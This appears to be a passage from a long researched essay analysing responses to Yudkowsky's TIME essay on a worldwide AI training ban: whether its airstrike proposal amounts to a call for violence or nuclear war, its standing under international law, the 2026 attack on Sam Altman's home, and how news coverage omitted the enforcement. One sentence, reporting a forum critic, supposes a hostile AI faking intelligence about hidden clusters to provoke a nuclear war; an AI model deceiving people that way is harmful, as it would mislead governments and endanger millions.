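The Effective Altruism Forum critic who had worked out Yudkowsky's meaning then argued against nuclear brinkmanship, which means pushing a dispute to the edge of war so that the other side gives way. The critic granted that the policy might make sense for someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain, but was writing for the majority on the forum, who thought extinction much less likely.

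The critic's main argument is a thought experiment with the countries reversed. Xi Jinping announces that AI is an imminent threat to humanity's existence and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will launch airstrikes on data centers in Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that the United States would comply at under 1%. Americans would suspect a bluff, and they would expect giving in to lead China to make another demand soon and other countries to copy the tactic.

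The United States would more likely speed up its AI research, hoping to develop a defense against nuclear weapons, take less care over safety, and hide its data centers where aircraft could not reach them. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or start bombing.

In the calculation, the ultimatum raises *q*, the chance of nuclear war, and leaves *r*, the reduction in extinction risk, at zero or below. If that is right, the policy is unjustified at any level of extinction risk, including 99%, because the strike or threat adds a chance of nuclear war without making extinction less likely. The critic therefore conceded more to Yudkowsky than necessary.

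The critic also argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would be willing to spend billions or trillions on alignment research, and could cut a holdout off from trade, the internet and computer chips. The risk of extinction in that world would be lower than it was in 2023, so a strike would have less to prevent. The critic added that a hostile AI, if one already existed, might want a nuclear war that it could survive. It would only have to use faked evidence, like a false report of hidden weapons, to convince the allies that Russia had secret clusters, and they would then risk a nuclear war over clusters that didn't exist.

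In the thought experiment, Xi makes his threat alone, whereas Yudkowsky wants a coalition that has already closed its own clusters and asks the holdout to accept the same limits. Accepting a rule that binds everyone is less humiliating for a government than obeying a rival's order. A coalition that included both the United States and China would have far more ways to put pressure on a holdout than China has in the story. These differences should raise the chance of compliance above 1%, though it is hard to say by how much.

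The critic had anticipated some of this, and replied that if a nuclear-armed country refuses to sign or negotiate, everyone is back to the original ultimatum. I think the critic is largely right about the worst case.

Countries that share the allies' fear of AI hardly need threatening, so the threat would mainly be aimed at countries that don't, and they are the most likely to treat it as blackmail.

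Another forum commenter made the same argument with nearly the same story, but in that version China gives the United States three months to disband OpenAI "or we will nuke you". Changing the weapon turns Yudkowsky's proposal into a nuclear threat, which he never made.

### The tweet about survivors

Three days after the essay appeared, someone on Twitter asked Yudkowsky how many people "are allowed to die to prevent AGI". He answered that enough people should survive, living close enough together, to form "a viable reproductive population, with room to spare", and that they would need a lasting food supply. As long as that held, he wrote, "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

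Yudkowsky later deleted the tweet, but Torres's article in Truthdig, *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* (2023), and a LessWrong user both quote it. Their wording matches, so it is probably reliable. The LessWrong version also includes the start of the question, in which the questioner reminds Yudkowsky that he has "gestured at nuclear risk". Torres leaves that out, although it helps to show that both the questioner and Yudkowsky had nuclear war in mind. According to the LessWrong user, Yudkowsky deleted the tweet because he worried that some people would take it as support for a nuclear first strike.

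The tweet is harsher than the essay in one respect. In the essay Yudkowsky accepts a risk of nuclear war, but in the tweet he answers a question about actual deaths, and the only limit he sets is that humanity must be able to recover.

Torres calculated how many deaths this would allow. Estimates of the smallest self-sustaining population range from about 150 to 40,000 people, so Torres subtracted 40,000 from the world's population of about 8.054 billion. Torres concluded that Yudkowsky thinks "more than eight billion people should be 'allowed' to die" so that humanity might one day reach the stars.

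The subtraction ignores "room to spare", but that hardly changes the total. The larger problem is that Torres leaves out Yudkowsky's belief that AGI would otherwise kill all eight billion people. On his premises, any survivors are a gain, even to someone who doesn't care about the stars. But he did mention the stars, and Torres had reason to notice. Torres objects more broadly to people who would sacrifice the living for a vast imagined future, and Yudkowsky had just given that future as the reason a remnant would be enough.

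The LessWrong user who preserved the tweet was more careful. He had seen no evidence that Yudkowsky advocated a nuclear first strike, but thought it fair to say that Yudkowsky "would trade nuclear devastation for preventing AGI". Someone replied that nuclear powers already do something similar by promising to answer an attack with retaliation that could destroy much of the world. The user answered that a government may make such a promise only to deter an attack, whereas Yudkowsky seemed actually to prefer the devastation to AGI. This difference is real, and the tweet supports the user's reading of Yudkowsky.

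Critics could cite the tweet for an apparent death toll, which the essay did not give, and the tweet did not mention a treaty or data centers. Torres cites the tweet alongside the essay, and also writes that Yudkowsky would have countries strike "even at the risk of triggering a 'full nuclear exchange'". The phrase "full nuclear exchange" is Yudkowsky's, but he uses it when he ranks preventing extinction by AI above preventing nuclear war. Where he accepts a risk, he writes only "nuclear exchange", without "full".

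Torres acknowledges that Yudkowsky proposes conventional first strikes and opposes nuclear ones, but asks why this matters if the result is a nuclear war that kills more than eight billion people. It matters because a conventional strike is less likely to start such a war, though Torres is right that the distinction wouldn't help anyone killed in one. A nuclear attack on a nuclear power would almost certainly bring a nuclear response, while a conventional attack on one building might not.

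Torres's later Truthdig article, *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025), describes the position as support for stopping AI even by military action "that risks killing billions of people in a thermonuclear war". This is much fairer, because it keeps the word "risks". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *That Alien Message The Animation* was less careful and wrote that Yudkowsky implies we should be "willing to cause nuclear war to enforce his priorities". Accepting a risk of war is different from being willing to cause one, just as people who drive to work accept some risk of a fatal crash, though few would say they are willing to cause one.

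### A correction in the Achiam thread

The reading of the essay as a call for nuclear war still came up more than a year later, in the comments on *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, a LessWrong post about OpenAI's head of mission alignment. One comment, which is not a correction of Achiam, begins "Eliezer did not call for enforcement via nuclear war" and quotes both the nuclear sentence and the March 31 note.

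On the day the essay came out, Achiam accused Yudkowsky of "calls for extreme violence" and mentioned airstrikes on rogue data centers. In the statements the post quotes on this subject, he does not accuse Yudkowsky of wanting nuclear war. The post's author mentioned only the use of "physical force" to enforce an agreement.

The correction was a reply to another commenter in the thread on *Joshua Achiam Public Statement Analysis*, who had written that "treaties are not usually enforced with nuclear war, for obvious reasons". The same commenter accepted that Yudkowsky "didn't explicitly call for violence", and pointed to an older comment by the user iceman as a fuller statement of the objection. The remark about treaties is true, but it implies that Yudkowsky wanted to use nuclear war for enforcement. In the essay, enforcement is by airstrike, and nuclear war is a possible unintended consequence.

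After the correction, the commenters argued about whether the actual proposal was so unusual. The person who had made the correction cited piracy as a case where states use force against people who never agreed to the rules. Another commenter accepted this but knew of no case in which states had enforced such a rule on a nuclear power, and thought this made the risk larger without changing the norm. The commenter whose wording had started the exchange disagreed, calling a strike on a nuclear power "a fairly extreme escalation" because states usually fight one another through proxies or in secret to avoid coming close to nuclear war.

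The reply was that Iran had recently fired a large number of missiles at Israel, which most people believe has nuclear weapons. This shows that a country can attack a nuclear power without causing a nuclear war, but Iran was not trying to make Israel give up a technology that Israel considered vital. The same person added that, as far as they knew, the United States had never directly struck a nuclear power on its own territory.

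## Was it a call for violence?

Even a conventional airstrike on a data center could kill everyone inside, so critics could accuse Yudkowsky of calling for violence without relying on the nuclear sentence. He did conditionally call for violence if the word covers any physical force that injures or kills people, but not if it means private attacks and other crimes, which is what people usually picture when they hear that somebody "called for violence". Some of his supporters describe the airstrike as ordinary treaty enforcement. That is harder to defend, because Yudkowsky has conceded that it would be extraordinary.

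### The March 30 note

Yudkowsky answered the charge on Twitter the day after the essay came out. He begins by saying that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein taught him to admit in his writing that politics rests on force. Orwell objected to governments that described massacres in vague official phrases, because the public then supported brutal policies without seeing the harm they did. Heinlein, a science fiction writer, thought that unarmed citizens should not feel superior to the police and soldiers who carried guns for them, and that people who eat meat should be willing to kill a chicken.

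By this standard, someone who proposes a treaty should say what it would take to enforce it. Yudkowsky says he was frank about force so that honest opponents could argue that the treaty isn't worth the force it would require. He objects to people who quote his frankness as proof that he favors violence. He is angriest with libertarians, whose reaction he calls "hysteria", and he warns that this reaction "may even encourage actual terrorism". He doesn't explain the warning, but presumably he feared that someone would hear that a well-known researcher endorsed violence, and believe it.

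He has a point about frankness. The pause letter also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree to one, and police would have had to enforce it. The letter reads as much gentler because it did not mention the police. But police action at home is much less drastic than bombing another country, so the omission explains only part of the difference in tone.

The note also undercuts a defense many of Yudkowsky's supporters use, that he proposed only a threat. He sees little moral difference between threatening force and using it, a view he attributes to Heinlein, and he grants that Orwell would probably have disagreed. Orwell would have cared how many people actually went to jail for refusing to pay taxes, which is few in a society where nearly everyone pays. Yudkowsky thinks both men have a point but places himself closer to Heinlein. Supporters can still side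 with Orwell, and they have a good case, since a threat that works kills nobody, but they can't attribute that argument to Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky instead distinguishes lawful from unlawful force. When people say they oppose violence, he writes, they don't ordinarily mean that nobody may punch a mugger or that governments should abolish taxes. He gives the example of a city council that enforces rules against building new housing. He thinks such rules are wrong and admits that they depend on force. But he argues that someone who shot a councilor over them would be misusing language if he then called the council violent. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that lawful force is always right or unlawful force always wrong. He accepts that one can make a case for John Brown, who led an armed raid in 1859 to start a slave revolt.

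He had used the word "violence" in this narrow sense before the March essay. On 10 February 2023 he complained on Twitter of a campaign to "FAKE the story" that alignment researchers advocate violence. When people accused him of inconsistency, he explained that he meant individuals initiating force. He still wanted police to exist, and he favored, in principle, police or even military action against laboratories that work on superpathogens. He also said he would back a treaty against large training runs with all his heart.

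If lawful force isn't violence, Yudkowsky still has to show that the airstrike would be lawful. His March 30 note refers to "the treaty and law I proposed" as if that settled the matter, but the airstrike would target a country that has not joined the treaty.

### Enforcing a treaty on a country that never signed it

LessWrong users argued about whether the essay called for violence in the forum's discussion of it. One quoted the airstrike sentence and wrote that it was "not in any way a call for violence or even military escalation". He reasoned that treaties with clear limits and known penalties generally make wars less likely, whether they deal with nuclear weapons, chemical weapons or borders.

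Another user replied, "It is absolutely a call for violence." He argued that bombing a country outside the agreement is not enforcement, because that country has agreed to nothing, and he compared the proposal to a robber's "Your money or your life." He did not say that the violence would be unjustified, but he wanted supporters who thought it justified to say so instead of pretending that airstrikes weren't violence. Yudkowsky asks for similar frankness in the March 30 note, so on this point he was closer to the critic than to the supporter.

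A third user wrote that, strictly speaking, the essay contains a conditional call for violence, but that people keep that phrase for extreme cases and don't apply it to normal tools of international relations, such as the ban on chemical weapons. Another critic answered that calling for the invasion of Iraq in 2003 was plainly a call for violence, even though mainstream people made it and justified it as self-defense.

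The Iraq comparison is a good answer to the idea that force stops being violence when respectable governments use it. It also shows the danger of acting on mistaken intelligence. The United States and its allies invaded over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have, and the allies in the essay would also be acting on what "intelligence says". The comparison is weaker on scale, because the invaders overthrew a government and occupied a country, while Yudkowsky wants to destroy a building. One supporter objected that a missile strike on a single compound isn't a war, but the country attacked could treat it as one, and Yudkowsky himself tells governments to accept the risk of a "shooting conflict".

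Someone then asked whether, by the critics' standard, proposing the death penalty for any crime would be a call for violence. The user who had made the robber comparison said yes, and gave the examples of executing women for abortion or people who leave Islam. This is consistent, but it makes the charge less damaging, because many laws and policies that people routinely propose would also be calls for violence. He soon lost patience with arguing over words and wrote that he thought Yudkowsky wanted states to coordinate to destroy large GPU clusters if other states disobeyed them, potentially killing people and risking a nuclear war that kills millions, because this would still be better than AI killing everyone. His summary is hostile and leaves out the treaty, but it is far more informative than saying that the essay was or wasn't a call for violence.

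Yudkowsky's March 31 note settles part of the dispute in the critics' favor. He concedes that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and writes that the TIME essay never claimed that "totally conventional normal means" could solve the problem. He says the plan would not be viable if every country had to join voluntarily. Striking countries that stay out is therefore a necessary part of his plan, and a paraphrase that omits it describes a much milder policy.

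Shapira used the milder version in his 2026 debate with John Alioto. He described airstrikes as a last resort against "a violator of the international democratically voted on treaty", and Alioto correctly told him that this misstated Yudkowsky's position. In his written statement, Shapira promises "zero violence" unless rogue actors "decide to break the treaty", but a country that never joined the treaty cannot break it. The essay also doesn't require a democratic vote.

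### What international law says

The Charter of the United Nations, which nearly every state has accepted, is the obvious test of whether the airstrike would be lawful. Article 2(4) forbids "the threat or use of force" against another state. The two main exceptions are self-defense if an armed attack occurs, and force authorized by the Security Council when it finds a threat to international peace. Building a GPU cluster is not an armed attack in any usual sense, so self-defense would be very hard to argue. The allies' public warning might itself violate Article 2(4), which also covers threats.

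The UN Security Council offers a better route because its decisions bind every UN member, including those that refused to sign a particular treaty. It could in principle ban large training runs everywhere and authorize a strike on a country that ignored the ban. Yudkowsky could then accurately call the strike lawful. One LessWrong user had assumed that the plan would work roughly like this, through a consensus of the big powers. But five countries can veto the Council's decisions, including Russia, the holdout in Yudkowsky's March 31 example. Russia would certainly veto an attack on itself. The essay doesn't mention the Council, and the strike it describes would be hardest to make lawful against the countries most able to build a large cluster.

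Yudkowsky's precedent, Israel's bombing of the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, doesn't support his case. The raid, on 7 June 1981, killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 487, which condemned the raid as a "clear violation of the Charter of the United Nations". The United States could have vetoed it but voted in favour. The Council also called on Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats in future and considered Iraq entitled to redress.

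Osirak is also a poor example of striking a non-signatory, because Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections, while Israel, which carried out the strike, had not.

Even an illegal raid might have kept Saddam Hussein from getting a nuclear bomb before he invaded Kuwait in 1990, as Yudkowsky claims. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), by the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, used Iraqi sources that had become available after 2003 and found that the raid had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical path. But it also led Saddam to start a secret weapons program where no firm one had existed, and a decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Defenders of the raid reply that he would probably have wanted one anyway, and that the reactor might have given him the material sooner. Yudkowsky's "might well have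 possessed nuclear weapons" is a defensible guess, though it can't be tested, and he presents only the evidence that favors it.

The other half matters for his proposal because a government that loses a data center to an airstrike may likewise build the next one underground. The allies would then need to find and bomb that one too.

### States and individuals

The arguments above concern what one state may do to another, so they don't make the essay an appeal to private individuals. There is still a difference between an air force and a man with a bottle of gasoline. Four cases show how to classify the airstrike.

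| Use of force | Who acts | Has the target accepted the rule? | Can the target avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police close a forbidden cluster in their own country | A state | National law applies whether or not the owner likes it | Yes, by obeying the law |
| Allies bomb a member of the agreement that cheats | States | Yes, by joining | Yes, by keeping the agreement |
| Allies bomb a country outside the agreement | States | No | Yes, if the allies announce the rule in advance |
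| Someone firebombs an executive's home | A private person | There is no rule | No |

The essay directly proposes shutting down computing clusters at home and being willing to bomb a cluster in a country outside the agreement. Its supporters tend to defend it as if it had proposed bombing a country that joined the agreement and then broke it. Its harshest critics sometimes talk as if it had proposed a firebomb attack.

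### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:40 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Security staff put out the fire, and police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, the same day. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026) quotes his published essay "A Eulogy for Man", in which he blames "a few insecure men at the top" for AI and praises a "Warrior" who is willing to kill for his ideas. In *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman*, Mills (2026) recalls interviewing him in January, after he had told one of Mills's colleagues that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs". The phrase refers to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing the head of a health insurance company.

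Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) report in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted murder and attempted arson, and that he pleaded not guilty. His lawyer and parents attribute the incident to a severe mental health crisis and call it a property crime at most, according to The News, in *Sam Altman recent attack raises fresh concerns about dark turn*. In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

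If the charges are true, a fear of extinction by AI probably contributed to the attack, but that doesn't connect the attack to the TIME essay. The passages from "A Eulogy for Man" that The Decoder quotes don't mention Yudkowsky, a treaty or airstrikes, and by 2026 a worried teenager could have come across the idea of extinction by AI in many places. Moreno-Gama had posted 34 messages on the public Discord server of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that its moderators had warned him about one of the messages and that he had no other involvement with the group.

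Other incidents that spring have even less to do with the essay. Someone fired a gun from a car near Altman's house two days later. Police booked two suspects for negligent discharge of a weapon, and an OpenAI spokesperson said the incident had no connection to Altman, though Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO's Home* (2026) counts it as another attack on him. The same article describes about 13 shots fired at the home of an Indianapolis councilman, where someone left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". The councilman had supported rezoning land for a data center against the wishes of many residents. Local disputes like this usually concern electricity and noise more than extinction.

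Shapira invited anyone who saw a link between the essay and the attack to debate him. Alioto accepted. According to the show notes, he considered Yudkowsky's words violent rhetoric that had "helped create this moment". In the debate he was milder, and said that holding people responsible for other people's crimes "makes no sense". Steven Balik, a short seller, said of Yudkowsky in Shapira's *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs* that "he's calling for bombing stuff". When Shapira objected, Balik retreated to the claim that Yudkowsky had mentioned airstrikes, which is true. He also said he thought Yudkowsky was mostly "full of hot air".

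Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* mentions the essay but doesn't quote the airstrike sentence. It makes a more serious argument that doesn't depend on that sentence. The writer asks why a consistent believer would stop at writing op-eds if extinction is a real prospect. The writer accepts that the movement's leaders have condemned the attack and seem sincere, but thinks their premises push followers toward violence once peaceful methods fail.

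### Yudkowsky's reply in 2026

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) says that people who attribute the words "bombing datacenters" to him have made up a quote. He had written "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Although TIME gave him only one day for the essay, he thought he had phrased that part carefully enough that nobody could take it for an appeal to "some guy with a truck bomb". He is right that the essay doesn't contain the phrase "bombing datacenters", and anyone who prints it in quotation marks as his has misquoted him. Using the phrase as a summary isn't fabrication, but it is a poor summary.

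He makes the same complaint about "nuking datacenters", and writes that a conventional missile would do. In the LessWrong comments on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, a reader brought up an old podcast in which he had imagined a surviving world where the United States and China had signed a treaty that involved using nuclear weapons. Another reader replied with a statement in which Yudkowsky took that back, said he had been speaking off the cuff, and apologized for the phrasing and the example. The podcast remark doesn't change what he wrote in TIME, but it means that some people associate him with nuclear strikes because of something he said, not because someone lied to them.

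In 2023 Yudkowsky relied on lawfulness to separate state force from violence, but in 2026 he puts more weight on whether people can predict the force and avoid it. A taxpayer knows that paying will keep the police away, whereas nobody can know what would satisfy every stranger with a grievance. He applies this to North Korea, imagining that it steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. The United States and China would tell it to shut the data center down or have it destroyed with conventional weapons. The TIME essay calls for the allies to declare their general position in advance, but it doesn't describe such an ultimatum to a particular country.

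"Predictable" describes the airstrike better than "lawful" does, because a country that has signed nothing can still foresee a strike and avoid it. The 2023 version was weak on predictability, since it didn't define a "large" cluster and a government can't be sure of obeying a limit it doesn't know. Yudkowsky now points to a draft treaty by his institute that would keep the specialized chips in a limited number of data centers under international supervision, which at least gives governments a rule they can follow.

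But the robber from the LessWrong thread is predictable too, and his victim can avoid being shot by handing over the money. Yudkowsky partly accepts this, writing that predictable force can still be terribly unjust, as when a lord takes two-thirds of a peasant's harvest. So the test separates an announced airstrike from a firebomb in the night, but an airstrike that passes it can still be wrong. One reader also doubted that states deserve credit for being predictable. He pointed out that governments often use force capriciously, and that in the English Civil War, Parliament had a better claim to be upholding the rules than the king it was fighting.

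Yudkowsky argues mainly that violence by people who share his fears about AI would not work. He says that if Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, tried to shut the laboratory down, Google would replace him, and if one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it would have used. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He writes that desperation doesn't make violence effective, just as killing puppies wouldn't cure a child's cancer. He adds that violence makes a movement lose public sympathy, and that he wants Altman to have no fear of "fire in the night".

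This reasoning is consistent with the TIME essay, since bombing one data center while the rest kept running would be futile whether an air force or a man with a truck bomb did it.

Some readers were uneasy that Yudkowsky argued against violence by pointing to its results. In 2023, a LessWrong user noted that his objections to individual violence seemed to be mostly that it was ineffective, and after the attack people asked him on Twitter whether terrorism would be worth it if it worked. He replied that he had not said that, and linked to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, which argues that people deceive themselves too easily to be trusted with exceptions to moral rules. The blogger Zvi defends the emphasis on results in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He writes that nearly everyone already agrees such attacks are immoral, so people who want to prevent them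 spend their time on the less obvious question of whether they work. He adds that violence would be wrong even if it were effective.

The evidence that violence is ineffective is decent but not overwhelming. One LessWrong reader who had reviewed research on protests estimated an 80% chance that violent protests don't work. He cited a meta-analysis of experiments in which people read news stories about protests. Reading about peaceful protests made participants somewhat more favorable to the cause, while the effect of reading about violent ones was too small to distinguish from zero. Another LessWrong reader objected that experiments like these miss the effects of intimidation over time, and that nobody wants to publish a paper showing that violence works.

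Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that slowing AI down a little is worth almost nothing. At least one reader who shared his goal disagreed, and thought local efforts to restrict AI had some value. Anyone who thinks a delay of a few months could matter has less reason to accept that violence is pointless, and would have to rely mainly on a moral rule against violence to reject it. Yudkowsky pointed to such a rule on Twitter, but in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* he chose not to dwell on morals and argued instead that violence would not work.

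## Which summaries left the use of force out?

Many people who heard of the essay never learned that it mentions an airstrike, so they couldn't argue over whether it called for violence. On 30 March 2023, a reporter at a White House press briefing quoted Yudkowsky's prediction that everyone will die but didn't mention how he would enforce a ban. Slashdot's excerpt from the essay and three news reports on the briefing leave out both the airstrike and the nuclear risk. Business Insider's headline mentions only the ban, though the article quotes the airstrike sentence further down.

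An omission misleads readers only if the missing part could change their minds, and the use of force could. Someone might support a worldwide ban on large training runs, then reconsider on learning that the countries enforcing it might bomb a country that refused to join, even at the risk of nuclear war. Futurism's headline about bombing data centers had the opposite fault, since it mentioned the enforcement but barely described the ban.

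### The question at the White House

The White House transcript *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (30 March 2023) includes a question about AI. Jean-Pierre, who spoke for President Biden, opened the briefing with Russia's arrest of the American reporter Evan Gershkovich, a school shooting in Nashville and the deaths of nine soldiers. The AI question came much later, just after a reporter asked whether Biden would attend a baseball game that season.

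The question came from Peter Doocy of Fox News, who began with the pause letter and asked whether the government would regulate AI as a thousand of "the world's smartest people" wanted. According to the White House transcript, Jean-Pierre pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles the administration had published the previous October. She added that a "comprehensive process" was under way and that she had nothing to announce.

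Doocy then said that "an expert from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute" believed that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause on AI development. He asked Jean-Pierre whether she would agree "that does not sound good". She and others laughed, and she told him that his delivery was "quite something". He said the prediction sounded crazy and asked whether it was. She returned to the comprehensive process and the blueprint, and said, "We have seen the letter."

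Doocy also asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware. Jean-Pierre said the administration was taking the matter very seriously and remarked on how dramatically he had put it. When he asked whether anything could be more dramatic than everyone on Earth dying, people in the room laughed again. She thanked him for "the drama" and moved on. The next reporter returned to Gershkovich and apologized for raising "a little more serious topic".

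Doocy quoted six of Yudkowsky's words accurately but changed the condition attached to them, from somebody building superhuman AI under anything like current circumstances to the lack of an indefinite pause. Yudkowsky would probably accept the change, since he expects the labs to build such an AI unless someone stops them. The word "indefinite" also partly conveys the ban, but Doocy left out that it would be worldwide.

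Doocy named neither Yudkowsky nor TIME, so Jean-Pierre may not have noticed that he had moved on from the pause letter to a quite different proposal. She kept talking about "the letter" and said she understood "their concerns", although Yudkowsky had refused to sign it.

The transcript marks general laughter four times, first after Doocy's deadpan question and not after the quotation. The reporters may have been laughing at his understatement more than at the prediction, and Jean-Pierre's first reply was about his delivery. But without any proposal attached, the prediction was easy to treat as a joke. Whether it sounded absurd or terrifying, it gave no one a policy to discuss.

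If Doocy had asked whether the United States would bomb a data center in a country outside an AI treaty, the reporters might have laughed at that too. But Jean-Pierre would have had to say something about war, and she could hardly have done that by citing the blueprint, whose principles cover matters like data privacy and algorithmic discrimination.

Doocy had little time and was asking about the danger, so he had less reason to mention enforcement than someone writing an article about the proposal. Some of Yudkowsky's supporters considered the exchange a success.

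### How reporters described the exchange

Three news reports mention neither an airstrike nor nuclear war. They also differ from the transcript or from each other on the day, the quotation and the laughter.

| Account | Day | Who made the prediction | What remains of the ban | Who laughed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House transcript | Thursday | An unnamed expert at MIRI | An "indefinite pause" | Jean-Pierre and the room |
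| Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* | Thursday | Yudkowsky, in "a recent op-ed" | An "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium | Jean-Pierre |
| Asher (2023), in *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* | Friday | An unnamed expert at MIRI | An "indefinite pause", printed as the expert's own words | Jean-Pierre and several others |
| Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* | Friday | An unnamed expert at MIRI | An "indefinite pause" | Jean-Pierre and the room |

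Jean-Pierre ended the Thursday briefing by wishing everyone a great weekend, which may be why two of the writers dated it to Friday.

Asher, writing in the Independent, moves the opening quotation mark to before "If there is not an indefinite pause on AI development", so he attributes Doocy's paraphrase to Yudkowsky. He also writes that the White House had seen "the letter from the institute". The only institute he has mentioned by that point is MIRI, Yudkowsky's employer, so a reader would think that MIRI had sent the letter. Further down he correctly attributes it to the Future of Life Institute.

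Mediaite's headline reads "Grilling About Slaughter of All Life On Earth In Robot Apocalypse". The part about all life on Earth is closer to the essay than Doocy's question was, because Yudkowsky does expect "all biological life on Earth" to die. The robots are an addition, since his own example involved made-to-order proteins. The Mediaite writer puts the first laughter directly after "literally everyone on earth will die", where the official transcript has none, so the room seems to laugh at the prediction. The writer also cuts Doocy's opening question about regulation, the only part of the exchange about what the government would do.

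The Fox News article is by far the best of the three. Its writer names Yudkowsky, gives his reason for not signing the pause letter and quotes two full sentences of the prediction. When the writer sought a real answer, Jean-Pierre referred Fox to the National Security Council, which advises the president on defense and foreign policy. The council had not commented after more than 24 hours.

The Fox News article nevertheless has the most serious omission, because it describes what Yudkowsky wants as well as what he predicts, but leaves out the use of force. According to the article, he "would go further" than the pause letter with a moratorium that is "indefinite and worldwide". A reader would conclude that he differs from the letter's signers only in wanting a pause longer than six months.

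The big difference is what happens to a country that refuses. Someone who read only the Fox article could agree with Yudkowsky without considering an airstrike or the risk of nuclear war.

The article is also misleading about what Jean-Pierre heard. It sets out Yudkowsky's prediction at length and then reports Doocy's question about whether it sounded good, so she appears to laugh in response to an argument, when Doocy had given her only six words of it.

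### The ban in the headline, the airstrike in the text

Bhaimiya's Business Insider article, *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology*, covers the essay itself. According to her headline, the researcher says "we should 'shut it all down,'" and calls for an "indefinite and worldwide" ban. The bullet points under it add only that he thinks the pause letter doesn't go far enough. Up to this point, she leaves out as much as Fox did.

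But further down, Bhaimiya prints the whole airstrike sentence, from "If intelligence says" to the end. A careful reader therefore learns the target, the means and that the country is outside "the agreement", although she hasn't yet mentioned any agreement. Her account of the airstrike is fair, but she leaves out both of the essay's statements about nuclear war, so readers don't learn what risk Yudkowsky would accept to carry out the strike.

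Both articles include the airstrike sentence, but Futurism made the opposite choice in its headline, which mentions bombing and leaves out the ban. Two people who had each seen only one of the headlines would have trouble believing they were discussing the same essay, and each could link to an article that seemed to prove the other wrong.

Bhaimiya's headline had room to mention the airstrike but didn't. Of its 28 words, 11 are about how the researcher "has been warning about the technology for over 20 years", while "enforced by airstrike if necessary" is five words long.

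An online bibliography lists the essay under its milder headline, *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), with an AI-generated abstract that includes the use of force. A single sentence covers the international agreements, the closing of clusters, the tracking of hardware and a willingness to enforce the ban "potentially through military means", and also says that stopping AI takes priority over avoiding nuclear conflict. The abstract's phrase "AI risk mitigation" is too weak for preventing human extinction, and the abstract omits that the target is in a country outside the agreement, but it makes clear that the plan involves armies. TIME's own blurb about a "bleak scenario" mentions neither the ban nor the use of force, though it is only nine words long.

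### An excerpt that stops early

Slashdot quoted several paragraphs of the essay on the day it came out. The excerpt covers the argument that nobody will get a second try at superhuman AI, and it ends with "If we actually do this, we are all going to die." Yudkowsky's policy comes later in the essay, so the only sign that he proposed anything is the headline, "We Need To Shut It All Down", which doesn't specify who should shut down what.

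Some commenters guessed that he wanted the United States to stop on its own. One of the top-rated comments objected that banning AI at home won't make anyone else follow, and compared the idea to a Chinese emperor's decision to give up exploration 500 years ago. Another commenter wrote that regulation "only applies to you", so American companies would lose the work to foreign ones. A third argued that if private companies held back, the world's militaries would extend their lead.

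Yudkowsky had answered all three in the part that Slashdot's editors left out. He had proposed a worldwide ban that made no exception for militaries, with airstrikes against holdouts. These answers may not be good, and someone who disliked the ban might dislike the airstrikes much more. But the commenters were criticizing a plan with an obvious gap, and they never got to judge how he proposed to fill it. Leaving out the use of force can therefore make Yudkowsky look naive as well as mild.

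Some of them also reacted badly to the prediction alone. One commenter, who favored strict regulation of AI, thought the phrase about killing literally everyone came across as "an irrational panic attack" or a bid for attention. Others defended it. The first comment in the thread suggested keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, apparently without knowing that the essay discusses nuclear war for a different reason.

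An Effective Altruism Forum user shared the essay on the same day, under the title *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, and also quoted selected passages. These overlap with Slashdot's selection but continue into the policy and include both the airstrike sentence and the nuclear one. Forum members argued about treaties, preemptive strikes and what to do about a country that won't sign, while many Slashdot readers argued about whether a chatbot could hurt anyone.

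The excerpts can't explain all of that difference. Many forum members already knew Yudkowsky's views and had less need to debate the basics, and Slashdot readers could have followed the link to TIME. But readers who hadn't seen the airstrike mentioned could hardly object to it.

### An encyclopedia's version

Wikipedia's article on Yudkowsky handles the airstrike better than any of these news reports because it explains in two sentences who would act, how and against what, and makes clear that he was asking countries to be ready to use force. It describes the essay as a case for international agreements, including an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. It adds that "participating countries should be willing to take military action" to enforce the moratorium, and gives the airstrike on a rogue data center as an example.

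The two sentences don't mention the location, so a reader will naturally think of a member country that breaks the agreement. Like Shapira's description of treaty enforcement, this version is easier to defend than what Yudkowsky proposed.

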